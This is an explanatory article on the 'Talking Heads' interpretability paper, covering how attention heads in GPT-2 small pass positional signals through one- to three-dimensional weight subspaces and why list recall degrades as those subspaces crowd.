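# "Talking Heads": low-rank communication channels between attention heads in transformers

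## How attention heads pass information, and what was known before the paper

A language model can complete a prompt correctly but fail when the items in it are reordered. The change looks irrelevant to a human reader, and nothing in the architecture explains why it should matter. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) traced one such failure, in recalling items from lists, to how the parts of a small model pass signals to one another.

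Attention heads are units that copy information from one place in a text to another. *Talking Heads* claims that heads in different layers communicate through very narrow slices of the model's internal state, one to three dimensions out of 768. It argues that a researcher can find these slices in the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) without running the model on any text, and that such a narrow slice becomes crowded as a list grows. Merullo posted the first version on 13 June 2024 and revised it in November 2024 and March 2025. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, listed the paper among its 2024 posters. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained model, and relies heavily on earlier studies of one model, GPT-2 small.

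### The residual stream

GPT-2 small splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. The vector at each position then goes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the earlier heads and MLPs have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

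Because each part only adds to the stream, whatever a head in layer 3 writes stays in the sum until a later part cancels it, and a head in layer 9 can read it directly. A head may write along only some directions of the 768-dimensional space. These directions span a subspace (a line has one dimension, a plane two), and two heads that use unrelated subspaces hardly interact, although they share the same stream.

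Space in the stream is still scarce. Each of the 144 heads can write to up to 64 dimensions, for a total of 9,216. That is twelve times the number the stream has, even without counting the MLPs. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare the stream's dimensions to bandwidth. They also point out that the stream has no natural axes, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A signal can therefore lie along a direction that mixes all 768 numbers, which makes it hard to find by inspection.

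### One head, two matrices

At each position, an attention head calculates how strongly to attend to that position and each earlier one, and moves information from the positions it attends to. It does this with four weight matrices, each of which maps between the 768 dimensions of the residual stream and 64 dimensions inside the head.

The query matrix W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query of 64 numbers. The key matrix W_K turns the vector at each candidate position into a key of the same length. The head multiplies query and key number by number and sums the products, which yields an attention score. Both steps are matrix multiplications, so one can merge them into a single 768 × 768 matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. Up to a constant factor, the score that position i assigns to position j is then

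x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

where x_i and x_j are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that sum to one. The value and output matrices merge in the same way into W_OV = W_O W_V, and the head adds to position i the weighted sum of W_OV x_j over all the positions j. The QK matrix thus sets where the head attends, and the OV matrix sets what it moves from there.

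Both merged matrices are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because everything passes through 64 numbers on the way. A head's output therefore always lies in one 64-dimensional subspace, and its OV matrix uses only the part of the input that lies in a second such subspace. Each subspace has a twelfth of the stream's dimensions. Merullo and his co-authors ask whether a signal between two heads takes up even fewer dimensions.

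### Query, key and value composition

The input to each attention head includes the output of every head in earlier layers, so earlier heads can influence later ones. Elhage and colleagues call this influence "composition" and distinguish three kinds, according to whether the earlier output alters the later head's queries, keys or values. Merullo and colleagues take one example of each kind from GPT-2 small. In their notation, "8.10" means layer 8, head 10, counting from zero.

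Heads 8.10 and 9.9 illustrate query composition. Head 9.9 is a mover head, which copies whatever token it attends to into the model's prediction. Head 8.10 is an inhibition head, which writes at the last position of the text, where 9.9 forms its query. This changes the query so that 9.9 attends less to a name that the text has repeated.

Heads 4.11 and 5.5 are an example of key composition. Head 4.11 is a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one just before it and records at the current position what that earlier token was. Head 5.5 is an induction head, which continues sequences that have occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Brown" and, much later, "Mrs" again. Head 4.11 has recorded at "Brown" that the previous token was "Mrs". Head 5.5's query at the second "Mrs" matches this information, so 5.5 attends to "Brown" and raises its probability as the next token.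 Induction heads are also common in much larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports them in models of 24 and 40 layers, where most form before the halfway point.

Heads 3.0 and 7.9 are linked by value composition. Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, attends from a token to an earlier copy of it and writes a record of the repetition. Head 7.9, an inhibition head, attends to the position with that record and moves the record to the position it is attending from. The earlier head changes what information the later head moves without changing where it attends. Together they act like a single head whose OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices.

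### The circuit for choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified a circuit in GPT-2 small that uses all three kinds of composition. A circuit is a set of model parts and the connections between them that together carry out a task. The task here is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In a test on more than 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

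The computation starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and output information that the name is repeated and where it first appeared. Two induction heads provide the same information in a different way. With the help of previous-token heads, they attend from the second "John" to "and", the word right after the first "John", so their output also indicates the first "John"'s position.

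The next step takes place at the final word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. Four inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, attend from "to" back to the second "John" (with an average attention of 0.51) and copy the record there. Mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, in layers 9 and 10, then form their queries at "to". The inhibition signal in those queries makes them attend mostly to "Mary" instead of to both names, and they copy "Mary" into the prediction. The inhibition heads attend little to the first "John", yet their output depends on its position, so they must get that information from the earlier heads. The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that lower the right answer's score and some that serve as backups.

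Wang and colleagues found these connections with a method they named path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, but only along the direct route from that head to a chosen receiver, such as the queries of the mover heads. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head mattered to that receiver. They repeated this test backwards from the prediction, finding first the mover heads, then the inhibition heads, then the heads that feed into the inhibition heads.

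This is strong evidence that the heads interact. The circuit kept 87% of the model's margin between the two names when every other head's output was replaced by its average over sentences without a repeated name. The evidence that the list of heads is complete is weaker, because disabling all the mover heads at once reduced the margin by only 5%, and the backup heads took over the copying.

Patching whole heads also does not fully show what the heads pass to one another. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which the identity of the repeated name and its position gave conflicting cues. They concluded that the inhibition heads send two signals, one about the name and a stronger one about its position. They did not know which of the 768 dimensions carried these signals, or how many did, so they could not tell how much information the connection can hold. Patching also requires a researcher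 to pick a task in advance and write matched sentences for it.

### A score computed from weights

An alternative is to look for the connection in the weights. Elhage and colleagues had described the whole residual stream as a communication channel. *Talking Heads* uses the term more narrowly, for a subspace that an earlier head writes to and a later head reads from. Such a shared subspace must be detectable in the two heads' weight matrices, because one determines where the earlier head writes and the other where the later head reads.

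Elhage and colleagues measured the overlap with what later work calls the composition score:

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖_F / (‖W₁‖_F ‖W₂‖_F)

W₂ is the OV matrix of the earlier head. W₁ is the later head's OV matrix for value composition, its QK matrix for key composition, and the transpose of its QK matrix for query composition. ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which measures the matrix's overall size. The product W₁W₂ describes what remains of the earlier head's output after the later head has read it. If the earlier head writes only where the later head does not read, the product is zero and so is the score. Dividing by the norms of W₁ and W₂ stops a head from scoring high merely because its weights are large.

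The score can never exceed 1, but for full-sized heads it stays far below that. For two idealised heads in GPT-2 small that use all 64 of their directions with equal strength, the score is 1/√64, or 0.125, if one head writes to exactly the directions the other reads from. If the two sets of directions are unrelated, the score is about 1/√768, or 0.036. If one direction coincides and the other 63 are random, it is about 0.039. A one-dimensional connection therefore raises the score so little that the effect is easily hidden by the variation that comes from real heads using their directions unevenly.

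The early results looked more encouraging than this. Elhage and colleagues computed the score for a toy model with two layers and no MLPs, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs fell below that baseline, but key composition between one previous-token head and several induction heads stood out, as their theory predicted. Part of this clarity came from a bug in their code, which they later reported. The code had computed a different quantity that responds strongly to induction heads and filters out other connections. The corrected diagram still shows the main link, along with more composition than the original.

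Other groups found the score hard to read even in models of that size. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model on an artificial image-labelling task and mapped its connections by switching heads off. The composition scores picked out the strongest connections, but they judged the scores "overall way noisier" than that map.

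The problem is worse in GPT-2 small. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) diagrams the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each kind of composition. Of the 46 heads in the diagram, 30 had no known role in the IOI circuit or in the related classes the authors had labelled. An unlabelled head may still have a real role that nobody has described yet, so the count alone does not show that the score is unreliable. But Yamagiwa and colleagues also give reasons to distrust it. The few directions in which a head's weights are strongest dominate the score, whether or not they relate to the signal, and a routine preprocessing of the weights changes the scores substantially.

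*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) found these connections between heads using a different method of ranking the earlier heads that feed a given head. An inhibition head was upstream of a mover head in 100% of its traces, a previous-token head was upstream of an induction head in 98%, and a duplicate-token head was upstream of an inhibition head in 97%.

Merullo and his co-authors knew from the work of Wang and colleagues which heads in GPT-2 small should score high. But when they computed the composition score between inhibition head 7.9 and the heads before and after it, its partners in the circuit were hard to distinguish from the other heads. Pairs of heads that patching had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

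## The signal that tells GPT-2 which name to avoid

The composition score compares whole heads, and each head writes along 64 directions at once. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the signal between two heads uses only one or two of these directions and that the others obscure it, so they split each head's matrix into simple pieces and scored each piece separately.

### Splitting a head into components

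The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum:

W = Σᵢ sᵢ Uᵢ ⊗ Vᵢ

Each term is a rank-1 matrix called a component. In an OV matrix, a component takes the part of the input along the direction Vᵢ, multiplies it by the strength sᵢ (the singular value), and writes the result along the direction Uᵢ. The Uᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are the Vᵢ. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 components, numbered from 0 in order of decreasing strength, so "8.10.1" is the second-strongest component of head 8.10.

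Because a component writes along a single direction, its composition score with a later head reduces to

CS = ‖W₁Uᵢ‖ / ‖W₁‖_F

where W₁ is the later head's matrix, as before. The strength sᵢ cancels out, so a weak component can score as high as a strong one if it writes where the later head reads. The whole-head score, squared, is the average of the squared component scores, weighted by sᵢ². One high-scoring component among 64 hardly moves that average, least of all if the component is weak.

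In the earlier example, two idealised heads share exactly one of their 64 directions, which raises the whole-head score only from about 0.036 to 0.039. When the components are scored separately, the one that writes along the shared direction gets 0.125, while the other 63 get about 0.036 each.

This works only if the signal lies along one of the directions the SVD picks out. The SVD takes those directions from the head's own weights, without regard to any later head. If a signal were spread across twenty components, each would score only slightly above the background, so none would stand out.

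### Two channels, and a pair without one

Merullo and his co-authors found components that stood out in two of the three cases they tried. Component 8.6.2 scored 5 standard deviations above the average for its head when paired with mover head 9.9. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component, including 7.9.6 and 8.10.1. The duplicate-token head 3.0 had two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which scored far above its other components when paired with 7.9.6. These two components separated repeated tokens from the rest quite well on long sequences of random tokens with some repeats.

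The method failed for key composition. No component of previous-token head 4.11 stood out when paired with induction head 5.5, although the two heads do interact. This may be because the signal needs many dimensions. Head 4.11 has to record which of some 50,000 tokens came before, whereas an inhibition head only has to distinguish two names. The signal could also use few dimensions that don't line up with the singular directions. Merullo and colleagues did not settle this and focused on the other two channels.

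Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found similar connections by starting from the later head. They applied the SVD to its QK matrix, kept only the components that accounted for the attention score on each prompt, and then looked for earlier heads that had written along those directions. For mover head 9.9, head 8.6 stood out, and 7.3 and 7.9 were also visible. Without the filtering, many heads scored high and the known partners were not evident. Their procedure chooses components automatically, while Merullo and his co-authors chose one or two by hand, using a score that ignores the input.

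The signal may be one-dimensional when it leaves head 8.6, but the heads at both ends use several dimensions to decide where to attend. Franco and Crovella found that 8.6 consistently used about six components of its QK matrix for this, and 9.9 used more. *Beyond Components* (2025) likewise describes 9.9 as combining three functions in separate subspaces: recognising entities, favouring new ones, and responding to inhibition. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) used a newer decomposition with thousands of pieces and found that three pieces of 8.6 contributed most to the inhibition signal received by head 11.10, which lowers the right answer's score. The number of pieces in a channel therefore depends partly on how one decomposes the weights.

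### Deleting components

A high score shows that one head writes where another reads. To test whether the model uses the connection, Merullo and colleagues edited the weights and measured an inhibition score on IOI sentences, defined as head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. A score of 1 means all the attention goes to the right name, 0 means the two names get equal attention, and −1 means it all goes to the wrong one.

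"Talking Heads" tests a component by setting its singular value to zero, rebuilding the head's value and output matrices from the remaining components, and running the model again. Deleting an inhibition head's highest-scoring component usually lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%. The exception was head 7.3, where the deletion alone had little effect. These drops are modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 directions from one head, and the other inhibition heads still sent their signals.

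They also did the reverse, deleting everything except one component in each inhibition head. The intact model's average inhibition score was about 0.7. Keeping only the component that composed most strongly with head 9.9 left a score of about 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value left 0.04. The composition score, unlike the singular value, therefore identified the components that matter for inhibition. More than half of the effect still disappeared, so one component per head does not carry the whole signal. Some of the lost effect may be the weaker signal about the name's identity that Wang and colleagues had inferred, but this experiment cannot separate that signal from the rest.

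### Steering the choice of name

Merullo and colleagues next replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a vector along the output direction of 8.10.1, scaled by a number α. They tested this on 200 prompts. The correct answer came first in half of them ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to"), and the repeated name came first in the other half.

Lowering α raised the inhibition score when the repeated name came first and reduced it when the right answer came first. Raising α did the opposite. So a low α makes head 9.9 avoid the first name and a high α makes it avoid the second, whatever the names are. The signal must be about position, because the inserted vector came from the weights and the chosen α and contained no information about "John" or "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already inferred a positional signal from conflicting sentences; here a single direction was enough to produce it.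 In normal runs, the sign of the activity along an inhibition component also depends on which position the model should avoid. The two signs can distinguish two positions, and the team combined three components for longer lists.

The duplicate-token channel gave a similar result one step earlier in the circuit. The researchers added vectors from the plane spanned by 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream just before the inhibition heads, at the first mention of one of the names. Adding or removing duplicate information this way changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

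Random heads and components outside the two channels did not produce these switches. One of the controls, component 8.3.0, has a higher composition score with head 9.9 than any inhibition component does. Yet scaling it did not switch attention between the positions, and deleting it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. A high composition score is therefore evidence that two components are connected, but not evidence of what the connection does.

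### The subspace illusion

Experiments of this kind face a general objection. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing a model's activity along a direction can alter its output as intended even if the model does not normally use that direction for the task.

Their argument concerns patching along a direction, which means running the model on one prompt but replacing the activity along that direction with its value from another prompt. Suppose the direction is the sum of two others. The first is disconnected, meaning that its value differs between the prompts but doesn't affect any later part of the model. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect later parts if its value changed, but its value is the same for both prompts. Patching along either one alone has no effect. But patching along their sum changes the activity along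 the dormant direction, because the prompts differ along the disconnected one.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so the input reaches the output only through h₃. If we run the network on the input 1 and patch in values from a run on the input 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. The patch leaves h₃ unchanged, even though its effect on the output makes it look as if the network stores its input along the patched direction.

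Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They patched between IOI sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, with the aim of making the model choose the wrong name, and measured success in two ways. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before)

where the logit difference is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. An FLDD of 0% means no change, 100% means that the preference for the right name has vanished, and anything above that means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model actually predicts the wrong name.

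The MLP in layer 8 sits between the inhibition heads and the mover heads but contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching all its activity gave an FLDD of −8%, meaning the model became slightly more confident in the right name. Yet an optimiser found a direction inside the MLP with an FLDD of 46.7%. When Makelov and his co-authors removed the disconnected part of that direction, the figure fell to 13.5%. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect could hardly reflect anything the layer had learned.

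Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the term "illusion". They argued that a network's activity naturally varies along directions that later parts ignore, so even a sound direction will usually have a disconnected part. As proof, they calculated that removing the disconnected part from h₃ in the tiny network and patching along what remains raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. But patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and they left the remaining vector shorter than that. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, so h₃ is no longer a counterexample. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so the tiny network cannot show whether the test works. Their general point that sound directions usually have a disconnected part does not depend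 on this example.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of FLDD is more relevant to *Talking Heads*. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%, but the model's prediction stays the same. They therefore relied on interchange accuracy and took the MLP direction's 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues preferred FLDD because several heads share the positional signal, and a single head can shift the preference substantially without changing the prediction.

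Both groups found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that does carry name position. Geiger also co-authored the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) presented at the ICLR conference.

### How well the channel stands up

To answer the objection, Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition channel between closely matched IOI sentences and reported an FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. For comparison, they cited −8% and 0% for a baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a single direction optimised with the gradient.

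| What the patch replaced | Source | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activity in the layer-8 MLP | Makelov and colleagues | −8% | 0% |
| The misleading direction in that MLP | Makelov and colleagues | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The inhibition channel | Merullo and colleagues | 97.5% | 35% |
| Gradient of the mover heads' attention | Makelov and colleagues | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | Makelov and colleagues | 123.6% | 54.8% |
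| A trained direction in that stream | Makelov and colleagues | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The "baseline" patches the whole layer-8 MLP, which takes almost no part in the task, so beating it proves little. The misleading direction is a more useful comparison, and the channel does much better than it on both measures. The gradient figures come from the direction to which the mover heads' attention is most sensitive, and they do not represent the best that a single direction can do. A direction optimised using the model's predictions switched the name about twice as often as the inhibition channel did.

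High percentages cannot rule out the illusion. The direct test is to remove the part of the direction that later heads do not read and see whether the effect remains. Makelov et al. did this for their trained direction in the residual stream, and the FLDD stayed at 127.5%. "Talking Heads" does not report the same test for its channel.

The other experiments in "Talking Heads" answer the objection better. The illusion requires one direction that is dormant in normal runs and another that later parts of the model don't use. The inhibition components come from the heads' write matrices, and they score high because head 9.9 reads from the same directions. Deleting a component weakened inhibition, even though deletion adds nothing to the residual stream that could activate a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction and found that the inhibition heads were the only heads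 whose output along it depended on the order of the names. This makes it unlikely that the channel is an artefact of patching.

How much of the signal the channel carries is less clear. An interchange accuracy of 35% means the model failed to switch to the wrong name in about two thirds of cases, and the deletion experiment left more than half of the inhibition score unexplained. Wu and colleagues found that patching a trained direction in any single layer-8 head never switched the prediction, and that patching heads 8.6 and 8.10 together switched it in less than 20% of cases. The success of steering 8.10.1 alone does not contradict this, because α could be chosen freely and the experiment measured 9.9's attention instead of the predicted name.

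### The same mechanism in Pythia-160m

Merullo and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in a second small model, Pythia-160m. Path patching on the IOI task pointed to one inhibition head, 6.6, which feeds a mover head, 9.5. One component of head 6.6, labeled 6.6.2, dominated the inhibition signal. An induction head, 4.11, also had strong value composition with 6.6.2, much as induction heads feed the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. There is less evidence than for GPT-2, partly because Pythia's rotary position embeddings prevent a clean calculation of the query composition score.

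Pythia's developers published 144 checkpoints, copies of the weights saved every 1,000 training steps, so the researchers could follow the component as it formed. They projected the activity of earlier checkpoints onto the final model's 6.6.2 and counted how often two sentences that differed only in name order fell on opposite sides. They also edited head 6.6 in the earlier checkpoints. Adding the finished 6.6.2 matrix strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The addition could work only if later heads in those checkpoints could already read a signal along that direction, before head 6.6 was sending it at full strength.

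## Why GPT-2 loses items in a list

In the name task, the inhibition channel only has to distinguish two positions, so a signal along a single line is enough. Merullo and colleagues built a recall test with an adjustable number of candidates to see how the same channel works with more than two.

### The Laundry List task

Each prompt in the Laundry List task has two sentences. The first lists N objects to buy. The second gives the order of purchase but breaks off before the last object, and the model must supply it. A prompt with three objects might read:

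"Today, I need to buy a pencil, a cup and an apple. First, I will buy the apple, then the pencil, and finally the"

The right continuation is "cup", the only object missing from the second sentence. The objects come from a pool of 22 everyday nouns, such as "jug", "leash" and "envelope", and the opening words of both sentences vary at random. Merullo and his co-authors generated 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20, 4,500 in all.

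"Talking Heads" shuffles the second list and words it differently from the first, so that copying a pattern would not be enough. In the example, an induction head would attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the final "the", which are "apple" and "pencil", and both are wrong. With only two objects, the task would be much like IOI.

GPT-2 small gives the right answer for 64% of the prompts with three objects and about half of those with four, and its accuracy keeps falling as the list grows. Some decline is expected, because choosing a listed object at random would be right 33% of the time with three objects and only 12.5% with eight. But the model also has a strong bias towards the last object in the list. Moving "cup" to the end of the first sentence makes the model more likely to answer "cup", although the right answer has not changed.

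The inhibition heads are highly active in this task. At the final word, they attend to all the objects repeated in the second sentence and steer the mover head away from those objects. Similarly, when ordinary web text is about to continue a series such as "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend to the items already named. This made the inhibition channel a natural place to look for the cause of the failures.

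### From a line to a three-dimensional space

The researchers first repeated the steering experiment from the name task, varying the strength α of one inhibition component at a time. With more than two objects, this moved the attention of mover head 9.9 only to the first or last object. The objects in between behaved as if they shared a single point on the line.

The attention formula suggests why. If we ignore the parts of the model between the two heads, adding α times a fixed direction to the query changes the attention score of object j along a straight line:

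s_j(α) = a_j + α b_j

Here a_j is the score without the signal, and b_j measures how strongly the object's key responds to the signal. Suppose three objects have the same a_j and responses of −1, 0 and 1. A negative α puts the first object ahead and a positive α puts the third ahead, but no value of α puts the middle object ahead of both. A second direction solves this if only the middle object responds to it, because a signal along that direction can raise only that object's score.

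Merullo and colleagues therefore combined three inhibition components. They set each one to values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 21³ = 9,261 combinations. For each combination, they ran all 250 prompts of a given list length and recorded which list position head 9.9 attended to most on average. Testing one list length took about 12 hours of GPU time.

"Talking Heads" lists the three components as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and "8.6.10". The last label is probably a typo for 8.10.1. Each inhibition head has one dominant component, and head 8.6's is 8.6.2, so a second component from that head would be surprising in the top three. An exact replication would need the correct label, but the interpretation of the results does not depend on it.

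The 9,261 settings form an orderly map, with one region for each list position. The first and last objects have their own regions, and each additional object occupies a new wedge of the space. As the list grows, the regions for the middle objects shrink into a small neighbourhood. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges become very small and start to fragment. Merullo and colleagues interpret this as a capacity limit, with the items in a long list crowding one another because the channel has too little room for them.

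Three dimensions do not impose a fixed maximum, though. Imagine a channel with only two dimensions, in which the objects' responses have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. A signal that points towards one object puts it ahead of all the others, however many there are. What shrinks is its lead. If the signal has strength r, the object's score exceeds that of its nearest neighbours by

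r (1 − cos(360°/N))

which is 1.5r for three objects and 0.19r for ten. The signal would have to be about eight times as strong to separate ten objects as clearly as three. A real channel is less regular than this, but the same trade-off applies. Crowding should therefore make the choice gradually less reliable as the list grows, with no sudden failure once the dimensions run out.

### Supplying the right position

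The map shows where head 9.9 attends for a given setting. Merullo and his co-authors tested whether a better setting would also improve the model's answers. They set the three components according to the position of the missing object in the first list. For example, if the answer was the second object, they chose a setting from the region for position two.

Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, about the same as the unmodified model with four. More generally, the edited model handled N objects about as well as the unmodified model handled N/2, although the gains shrank for long lists.

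These are large improvements from changing three numbers, but the edit is not a practical fix because it requires already knowing where the answer is in the list. Normally, the model has to compare the two sentences, identify the missing object and turn the result into a signal for the mover head. The researchers did the first two steps themselves and supplied the signal. Their experiment shows that the three-dimensional space can be used to direct head 9.9 to a chosen list position, and that this often changes the prediction. It does not show that the model could find the right setting unaided.

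The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. Merullo and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so they may have chosen the regions and measured the accuracy on the same 250 prompts. With eight objects, each list position is the right answer in only about 31 of those prompts if the answers are evenly spread. Picking the best of 9,261 settings on so few examples could easily inflate the result. The risk is smaller with three objects, where the regions are large and each position has about 83 prompts. It is also smaller if the researchers chose settings by where head 9.9 attended, which is what the map shows, instead of by accuracy.

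### Crowding or poor steering

Two faults could make the model lose an item. One is crowding, where the regions are too small or too fragmented for any setting to pick out the right object reliably. The other is poor steering, where a good setting exists but the earlier heads fail to produce it. Merullo and colleagues invoke both. They believe that the model cannot move through the space well enough on its own, and that longer lists make this worse by dividing the space into smaller areas.

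The results for short lists suggest that the model steers poorly. With three objects, the regions are large and neat, but the unmodified model fails on 36% of prompts. Supplying the right setting reduces the failure rate to 14%, so in many of the failures the model did not produce a setting that would have worked. Accuracy also falls to about half at four objects, long before the map begins to fragment.

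Crowding better explains the failures that remain in longer lists. With eight objects, the model still fails about half the time even when the researchers supply the position. The share of failures that this edit cannot repair thus grows from 14% with three objects to about 49% with eight, as one would expect if the regions were becoming too small. But other parts of the model could also be responsible. Some may favour the last object regardless of what the inhibition heads write, and more candidates give them more chances to interfere. The 14% that remains with three objects, where there is little crowding, suggests that such causes exist. One could separate these causes from crowding by checking whether head 9.9 attended to the right object in the prompts that still failed, or by adding a fourth component and seeing whether the regions became clearer.

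The bias towards the last object is harder to explain by crowding. Small regions in the middle of the map would make middle objects hard to select, and Merullo and colleagues note that this resembles earlier findings that language models make less use of information in the middle of a prompt. But scaling a single component can select the first object as easily as the last, and the model favours only the last. Something else must push the signal, or the prediction, towards the end of the list.

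### Larger models

Merullo and colleagues also ran the Laundry List task on larger OPT and Pythia models, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy still fell as the lists grew, but more slowly, and Pythia 6.9B did well up to around ten objects. The researchers explicitly did not claim that the problem would persist with further scaling. They expected larger models to develop mechanisms with more capacity, but left open whether those would be of the same kind.

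Later studies of larger models are relevant to that question, although they use different tasks. Most concern binding, the way a model keeps track of which items in a text belong together. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to connect "pie" with "Ann". Earlier work on short lists had suggested that models do this by position, first finding that "pie" is in the second pair and then retrieving the name from that pair.

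Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this holds for longer lists. They studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and compared three mechanisms:

- A positional mechanism fetches the answer from the pair with the right number in the sequence.
- A lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the pair that contains it.
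- A reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer, which an earlier step has already found.

The researchers designed pairs of prompts for which the three mechanisms would produce different answers. In one pair, the first prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The second lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the residual-stream vector at the last position of the second prompt and inserted it into the run on the first. If the vector encodes "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the insertion has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

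With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the position that the inserted vector indicated, because the position signal there identified roughly the right part of the list but not a single group. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this, and a model combining all three matched the language models' predicted probabilities with 95% agreement.

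This is the closest parallel to the crowding in GPT-2, because the position signal here also works at the ends of a list and becomes imprecise in the middle. The consequences differ because larger models have other ways to find the item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues moved the whole vector at the last position, so their experiment does not show how many dimensions the position signal occupies or whether a lack of room causes the imprecision.

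The number of dimensions is what Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, set out to measure. They looked at individual attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B that attend to the right item in a binding task with nine pairs of objects and boxes. For each head they compared the query vector q with the key vectors k of boxes whose place in the list matched the question, and with the keys of boxes whose place did not:

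ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | mismatch]

E is the average over many prompts. The subtraction removes whatever the two cases have in common, so ΔC contains only the part of the interaction that depends on list position. The researchers then applied the SVD to ΔC and counted the components needed to capture 99% of its squared size. On small attention heads they had trained on artificial data, this procedure recovered the true number of dimensions as long as the head had room for all its features.

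In Llama, list position usually took up two or three dimensions, while the identity of the object in the question took up nine or ten. The number of dimensions differed between heads but levelled off as Lee and colleagues added more pairs. Position in this much larger model thus takes up about as few dimensions as the inhibition space in GPT-2, and the items in a longer list have to share them. Crowding could therefore arise, but they did not test whether it causes errors. They measured the position signal where a head reads it but did not trace it back to the heads that write it, so they did not establish a complete channel.

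They tested whether the heads use these dimensions by swapping the position coordinates between the correct box's key and another box's key. This moved part of the head's attention to the wrong box. Also swapping the coordinates that encode the object's identity moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The heads therefore combine position with content, which agrees with the mixture that Gur-Arieh and his co-authors found.

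Other heads select list items by content alone. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a small number of heads whose queries encode a condition such as "is a fruit". They could extract this condition from one prompt and apply it to a different list, even in another format or language. Lee and colleagues found that in such heads in Llama, each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, occupied a single dimension. Swapping two items' coordinates in this five-dimensional space moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other. These results support the general idea that attention heads use low-rank signals, but the mechanism differs from GPT-2's list indexing because the signal describes what an item is instead of its position in the list.

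Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that models sometimes evaluate each item as they read it and store the result as a flag on the item. This strategy could not solve the Laundry List task by itself. Attention only works backwards, so the model processes the first list before it reaches the second and can't flag the object that the second list leaves out. It can still flag the second mention of a repeated object.

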